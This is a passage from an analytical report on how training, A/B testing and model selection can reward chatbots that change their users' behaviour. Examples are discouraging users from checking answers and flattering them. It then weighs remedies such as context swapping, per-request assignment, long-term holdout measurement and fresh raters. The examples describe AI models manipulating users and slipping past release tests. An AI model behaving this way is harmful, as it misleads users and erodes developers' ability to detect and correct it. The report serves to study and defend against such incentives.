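Many people use more than one chatbot. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of seven AI assistants in late 2025. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the past six months and 52.9% at least three. Respondents were recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and about 80% used AI daily, so these figures probably overstate how common this is among ordinary users.

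Broader surveys also find overlap. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of US adults said they use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot. The percentages for all seven chatbots add up to 116%, even though the base includes adults who use none, so many people must use more than one. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that, in surveys of about 100 companies, the share of large companies using models from at least three families rose from 68% to 81% between May 2025 and January 2026.

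Rivals share the gain from influence only if people also use them for similar things. If someone uses one chatbot for code and another for travel plans, a habit of not checking code benefits only the first. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* provides some evidence that people use several chatbots for the same task. Among its respondents, 70% used ChatGPT for learning and self-improvement and 60% used Gemini, so at least 30% used both. Some people also use a second chatbot to check the first, as four participants in *One Is Not Enough* did, which makes it harder for any one chatbot to discourage checking.

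Market shares are far from equal, however. The American Bazaar reported that ChatGPT had 46% of the market at the end of May 2026, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. We can put these shares into the earlier calculation, assuming that influenced users spread their later ratings in the same proportions:

| | Recovers with nothing tied | Recovers with a fifth tied |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.46 | 0.57 |
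| Gemini | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Claude | 0.10 | 0.28 |

At a cost of 0.3, influence would be worthwhile for ChatGPT's provider even if none of the effect were tied. Gemini's provider would need some of the effect to be tied, and Claude's provider would need slightly more than a fifth of it to be. Sharing users therefore offers the least protection against the largest provider, which also has the most users to influence.

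Nobody seems to have measured the share of users who are tied to one provider, but people can clearly switch. ChatGPT's market share was 50% in January 2026, four points higher than in May. Among the 69 paying ChatGPT users surveyed by Awan and colleagues, 20% said they would move to a competitor if the price rose by a quarter, while 43% said they would keep their plan. These are stated intentions from a small group.

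New versions may still inherit most of their provider's users. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that when a new Claude Sonnet came out, the models that lost use were mainly earlier versions of Claude Sonnet. If chatbot users behave similarly, much of the benefit from influencing them would go to the same provider's next version.

The survey also suggests that people prefer the assistant they started with. Respondents whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, while those who started with another assistant rated their satisfaction with ChatGPT at 2.82. Awan and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring or habit, but note that a one-time survey can't establish the cause. People who started with another assistant may have different needs, and some who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had probably stopped using it.

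Even if habit explains the whole gap, habit would favour whichever provider reached people first. It would favour influential models only if some models create stronger habits than others, and the survey didn't compare models on this. Some loyalty also comes from sources other than the model. PYMNTS found that 73% of Android users of dedicated AI platforms used Gemini, compared with 49% of those on iPhones, and attributed the difference mostly to Gemini being the default on Android.

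## Ways to remove the incentive

Competition does not reliably protect users, and it protects them least from the largest provider. Developers who want to keep the incentive hidden therefore have to change how they train, compare and release their models. A model is favoured for changing its users only if that model, its successors or the behaviour responsible gets credit for the better ratings. Developers can break this link at several points in the cycle, but each option has drawbacks.

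### Rotating models among environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping for outer loops that select among models. N learners train in parallel in N copies of the same environment. After every step, each learner moves to the next copy in a fixed order, so it returns to its first copy only after N steps. If N is larger than the number of steps between selections, no learner revisits a copy before the outer loop compares the learners.

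In the prisoner's dilemma against one's past self, rotation means that each learner plays against whichever learner used that copy last. Suppose one of ten learners always cooperates and the others always defect. Their rewards per round are:

| | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| The cooperator | 0 | −1 |
| The learner that enters each copy after the cooperator | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| The other eight learners | −0.5 | −0.5 |

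Without rotation, the cooperator ranks first and the outer loop copies it. With rotation, cooperation still produces the extra point, but a defector receives it, so the cooperator ranks last and the outer loop replaces it.

In both of the paper's test problems, context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level without an outer loop. It also worked with Q-learning and when REINFORCE was the outer loop. The clearest exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The paper doesn't explain this. One possible reason is that a learner in such a small population is more likely to follow its own copy around the rotation, which would return some of the benefit to it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

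The rotation rule also protects only against effects that fade before the learner returns. In this game, the benefit of cooperating comes exactly one round later, but a change in users that lasted longer than N steps would still be there when the learner returned.

The same idea applies to the two chatbot candidates from earlier, where A discourages checking and B doesn't. When each kept its own users, A won the second period by 74% to 70%. If the developer swaps the two groups of users after the first period, B wins by 75% to 69%, because B gets the users A discouraged from checking and A gets users who still check.

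This overcorrects, because the remark's immediate effect is a loss of only one point, and B now leads by an average of 3.5 points over both periods. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) describes the general problem. When each person receives two treatments, and half receive them in the opposite order, the carryover cancels only if it is equally strong in both directions. Here it doesn't cancel, because only A changes its users.

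Overcorrection can do harm even if the aim is to discourage influence, since it also penalizes influence that helps users. A chatbot that taught its users to write clearer requests would be at a disadvantage, because its rival would receive the better-prepared users.

In the simulated news recommender, context swapping did not noticeably slow or reduce the drift in users under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment, because its copies start with identical users who then diverge, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in the next. Groups of real users would diverge too, especially if each chatbot adapted to its own group.

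### Assigning versions by request

A company can get a similar effect in a live test by choosing a version at random for each request instead of for each user. The choice doesn't depend on a user's history, so every candidate serves the same mixture of changed and unchanged users. In the 28-day test, the candidate with the remark won by 1.3 points when each user stayed with one version. With assignment by request, it would lose by one point, however many users had stopped checking.

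Airbnb uses an even closer comparison for its search results. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2025) describes a system that runs two ranking algorithms on the same search and merges their lists. A coin flip decides which algorithm's listing comes first in each pair, and a booking counts for the algorithm that supplied the listing. This needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an ordinary A/B test. In 29 cases where Airbnb ran both kinds of test, the two agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6.

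One of the disagreements involved an algorithm that gave some weight to a goal other than bookings. It had no effect on bookings in the ordinary test, but it clearly lost when users saw its listings next to more attractive ones. A chatbot that gives accurate but unwelcome answers could lose in the same way if users repeatedly see answers from a more flattering candidate.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a method in which each user sees only one algorithm's results while the system computes both. It went wrong mainly when one algorithm used recent information about the user better than the other. The stronger algorithm then benefited from engagement that the weaker one had generated.

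Assigning requests rather than users to candidates has the same weakness. Sharing users removes a candidate's advantage from changing them only if the change benefits every candidate equally. This holds when users stop checking answers, but users who have become attached to a warm tone still favour the warm candidate.

Assignment by request also hides slow harm. If one candidate uses misleading headlines and users gradually lose trust, they will trust the other candidate less as well. The misleading candidate keeps its immediate clicks, while the loss of trust hurts both candidates' results. A developer who switched entirely to this kind of test would therefore be less able to detect slow harm, which is one of the main reasons for running long tests.

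### Measuring the change in users separately

Google found a way to measure slow changes in users separately from a new version's immediate effect. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examines how the ads on Google's search pages affect people's later willingness to click on ads. Running a longer A/B test didn't work because the immediate effect of a change varied with the season and with other updates, and this variation could be larger than the slow effect on users.

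Their design combines persistent and daily assignment:

1. One group of browsers, which Google recognises by their cookies, receives the new treatment throughout the study, usually for about three months.
2. Each day, Google draws another group at random from a large pool and gives it the new treatment for that day. On almost all other days, these browsers receive the old treatment.
3. Google compares the two groups on the same day. Both are receiving the new treatment, so a difference between them must come from what they received before.

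As a further check, Google can give everyone the old treatment after the study and see whether the groups still behave differently.

In the chatbot example, 93% of the persistent group would have stopped checking by day 28, and the group would give the version with the remark 73.7% approval. A group that first used this version that day would give it 69%. The 4.7-point difference is due to the change in users. Subtracting it from the 3.7-point lead that this version has over the one without the remark leaves −1 point, which is the remark's immediate effect.

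Google applied the method to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. Users' willingness to click moved roughly exponentially towards a new level, and the direction depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. Partly because of such studies, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile pages over two years.

Google used these measurements to add predicted long-term effects to the score by which it judges changes. This rewards influence on users instead of removing the incentive for it. With ads, this helped users, because bad ads make them click less. A chatbot developer who did the same with approval ratings would reward the remark for the 4.7 points. The developer would have to subtract those points to hide the incentive.

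*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer estimator that needs less data. It compares groups that joined an experiment on different days and gives more weight to the more precise comparisons. In a test that added artificial effects to the click records of 41,768 users, its confidence intervals were half as wide as those of Google's method.

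They also simulated a streaming service that adds advertisements between streams. The advertisements drove users away, and the total value of future clicks fell. The long-term effect still looked harmless when measured by clicks per active user, which rose at first and then returned almost to normal. A chatbot developer who looked only at the remaining users could similarly miss that the people who like to check facts had left.

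Developers also need to know how long a change in users lasts, for instance to decide how long to wait before testing the same people again. Some companies run switchback experiments, which switch everyone back and forth between two versions. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives tests for whether earlier assignments still have an effect after one period, two periods and so on. The results provide a lower bound on the duration, so they can show that a waiting time is too short but not that it is long enough.

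### Ratings from people who have not used earlier versions

The most direct remedy is to collect ratings from people whom no earlier version of the model has influenced. They would rate the remark only on its immediate effect, so it would lose by one point in training, model selection and a release test.

Using such raters for only part of the score may not be enough. In the second period of the earlier example, the candidate with the remark leads by four points among its own users and trails by one among new raters. If new raters count for a share w of the score, its lead is

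4(1 − w) − w = 4 − 5w

The remark gives an advantage until w reaches 80%. In general, to remove this advantage, w has to exceed 1 − c/Δ, where c is how much the behaviour lowers the immediate rating and Δ is how much higher changed users rate any answer. The smaller c is and the larger Δ is, the less a developer can rely on ordinary users for feedback.

Large platforms already withhold new features from some users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes how Facebook keeps a holdout group out of all its experiments to measure their combined effect over time. A chatbot company could keep a group on an old version and ask its members to rate answers from new versions. But the old version will have influenced these users, and every rating session exposes them a little to the new one.

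If each person gives ten ratings before the company has to replace them, a version that needs 100,000 ratings would need 10,000 new people. This may be affordable for a company that releases a version every month. Cursor, which releases a new version about every five hours, would need more than 300,000 new programmers a week.

New raters also differ from regular users. They may be less skilled at using chatbots, and they can't report problems that only appear after weeks of use. Many will have used a rival's chatbot. Like regular users, they enjoy flattery, so selection still favours behaviour that influences people and earns a good rating within the same conversation.

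### Keeping logs separate

One remedy for the bias of pooled logs is random variation within each version. The other is to train each model only on data from its own users, as Merkov and colleagues did in their simulated A/B test.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies the same remedy in A/B tests. When two algorithms train on shared data, each can benefit from what the other's users reveal. The paper reports signs of this in a large recommender system, where some countries received an algorithm that promoted recent content. Users in countries that kept the old algorithm also engaged more with the promoted content if their viewing habits were similar to those in the first group.

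Training each algorithm only on data from its own users prevents such spillovers but can introduce a new bias. If one algorithm serves 5% of users and the other 95%, the first may do worse simply because it has less data. A company can avoid this by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis.

Another disadvantage of separate logs is that they can reward a model for influencing its users. Brennan and colleagues want an A/B test to include the feedback loop between an algorithm and its own users and exclude loops between rival algorithms, while context swapping does the reverse. If each candidate trains on data from its own users and the company also judges it by those users, the candidate keeps the full benefit of having changed them. A developer who separates the training data therefore still needs new raters, or assignment by request, to choose between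 the resulting models.

Separation is also difficult in a running product. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that completely isolating two algorithms is often infeasible. *BAFF* (2026) describes a test on an advertising platform that gave all traffic to one reference model until no other model's logs remained in its training data. The test allowed only two days for this to limit the business risk. Two days can be enough to replace the logs, but a user who has stopped checking answers may keep that habit for much longer.

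### Mixing in independent data

Independent data limit how much of the earlier versions' influence survives plain retraining. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* works this out for language models that train on a mixture of human text and text by the previous model. If λ is the share of model-generated text, the next model's distribution of words is

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ

where P* is the distribution of the human text. Subtracting P* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the distance from the human distribution by λ. With 10% human text in every round, the distance halves in about seven rounds.

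The first model's influence still approaches zero if the share of human text shrinks over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and half of the first model's influence remains forever.

Keeping all old data makes the process much slower, because old model-generated text stays in the pool and dilutes each new batch of human text. Suppose each round adds a fixed amount of new text to the pool, 10% of it human-written. After t rounds, the remaining distance is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

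These results assume unlimited data, models that reproduce their training distribution exactly, and human text that models don't affect. If people start to write like the chatbots they use, their text will carry some of the chatbots' influence into the supposedly independent data. The same applies to ratings from regular users. Text from before chatbots became common avoids this problem, but it doesn't cover recent events or new uses.

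### Estimating the strength of feedback

A developer who knew how strongly a model affects its own data could correct for it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proves that, in its watch-time model, two consecutive retraining steps are enough to find out. Without a penalty on large predictions, each prediction equals a constant signal plus β times the previous prediction. The constant drops out when we subtract one step from the next, which leaves

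β = (latest change in the prediction) / (previous change in the prediction)

If successive versions predict 1, 1.9 and 2.71 minutes for a video, the changes are 0.9 and 0.81, so β is 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 times the first prediction from the second leaves 1 minute, the time people would watch if the platform predicted zero. If many videos have the same β, the paper combines their changes into a single estimate of it. If β differs between videos, the platform can calculate it for each one.

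This correction lets a platform rank videos by what people would watch without its influence. In the earlier example, where strong feedback lifted a worse video above a better one, the correction would put the better video first. The developer can also use the estimate to judge how large a penalty is needed to keep retraining stable. However, the corrected numbers no longer predict how long people will actually watch.

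The method fails when conditions change between versions. The table shows three cases in which the first version predicts zero:

| | True β | Signal in the two rounds | Predictions | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady conditions | 0.9 | 1, then 1 | 0, 1, 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Interest in the video grows | 0 | 1, then 1.9 | 0, 1, 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Interest in the video fades | 0.9 | 1, then 0.1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

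In the second case, the platform has no influence, but its predictions are identical to those in the first. In the third, a strong influence goes unnoticed because fading interest exactly offsets it. The paper shows that ratios of successive changes can't separate the two causes without further assumptions about how conditions change. The method also has nothing to measure once the predictions stop changing.

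Gower-Winter and colleagues force some predictions, which can separate the model's influence from outside changes. But their detector failed on a dataset in which only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class, so it may also fail on feedback as rare as Meta's heart reactions. They also tested a standard detector that raises an alarm when a model's errors increase. It missed the model's influence in every scenario, since influence doesn't have to increase errors and can even reduce them. A company that watches only for falling ratings would likewise miss influence that doesn't lower them.

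### Weakening selection

Companies can also weaken the selection. Comparing fewer candidates on how often users return slows selection for influence, but it slows selection for everything else that brings users back, including usefulness, by the same proportion. It is better to change the measure, for example to ratings from new people, which can lower the correlation between score and influence while still rewarding good answers.

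Behavioural tests that can block a release, such as those OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o rollback, remove candidates regardless of how much users like them. They offer less protection if a company tests many candidates. Suppose three of ten candidates discourage checking, the test has a 90% chance of catching each one, and any that pass will win the A/B test. The company then has a 27% chance of releasing a model that discourages checking. With nine such candidates among thirty, the chance is 61%.

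Training each new version from an older checkpoint also slows selection, because the new version inherits fewer of the selected version's behaviors. But the company has to pay for the extra training, and the new version loses useful skills that earlier versions learned from users, unless it can relearn them from the data.

None of these measures controls what rival companies do. Users are better protected if they can easily switch providers, for instance by taking their chat history and saved preferences with them. That would reduce the part of the effect tied to one provider. But the largest provider could still gain from influence, and providers that train on rivals' answers could still copy the habits in those answers.

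The remedies fit the parts of the cycle as follows:

| Part of the cycle | Main remedies | What they give up | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | Independent data in every round; correcting for estimated feedback | Cheap data from current users; accurate predictions of what they will do | Influence that people carry into the "independent" data; feedback hidden by changing conditions |
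| Pooled logs | Random variation and comparison within each version; separate logs | Some answers that users would prefer; part of the data | Influence rewarded within the same conversation |
| Model selection | Context swapping; raters who have not used earlier versions | Credit for teaching users; adaptation to particular groups; feedback from experienced users | Effects that outlast a full rotation; flattery that also pleases new raters |
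| Release decisions | Assignment by request; behavioural tests; fewer candidates; fresh training | Warning of slow harm; some selection for usefulness; skills learned from users | Attachment to a trait that only some candidates have; behaviour that nobody tests for |
| Competition between providers | Easier switching, including portable chat histories | Some of the loyalty that rewards a provider for adapting to its users | Influence by a provider with a large market share; habits copied from rivals |
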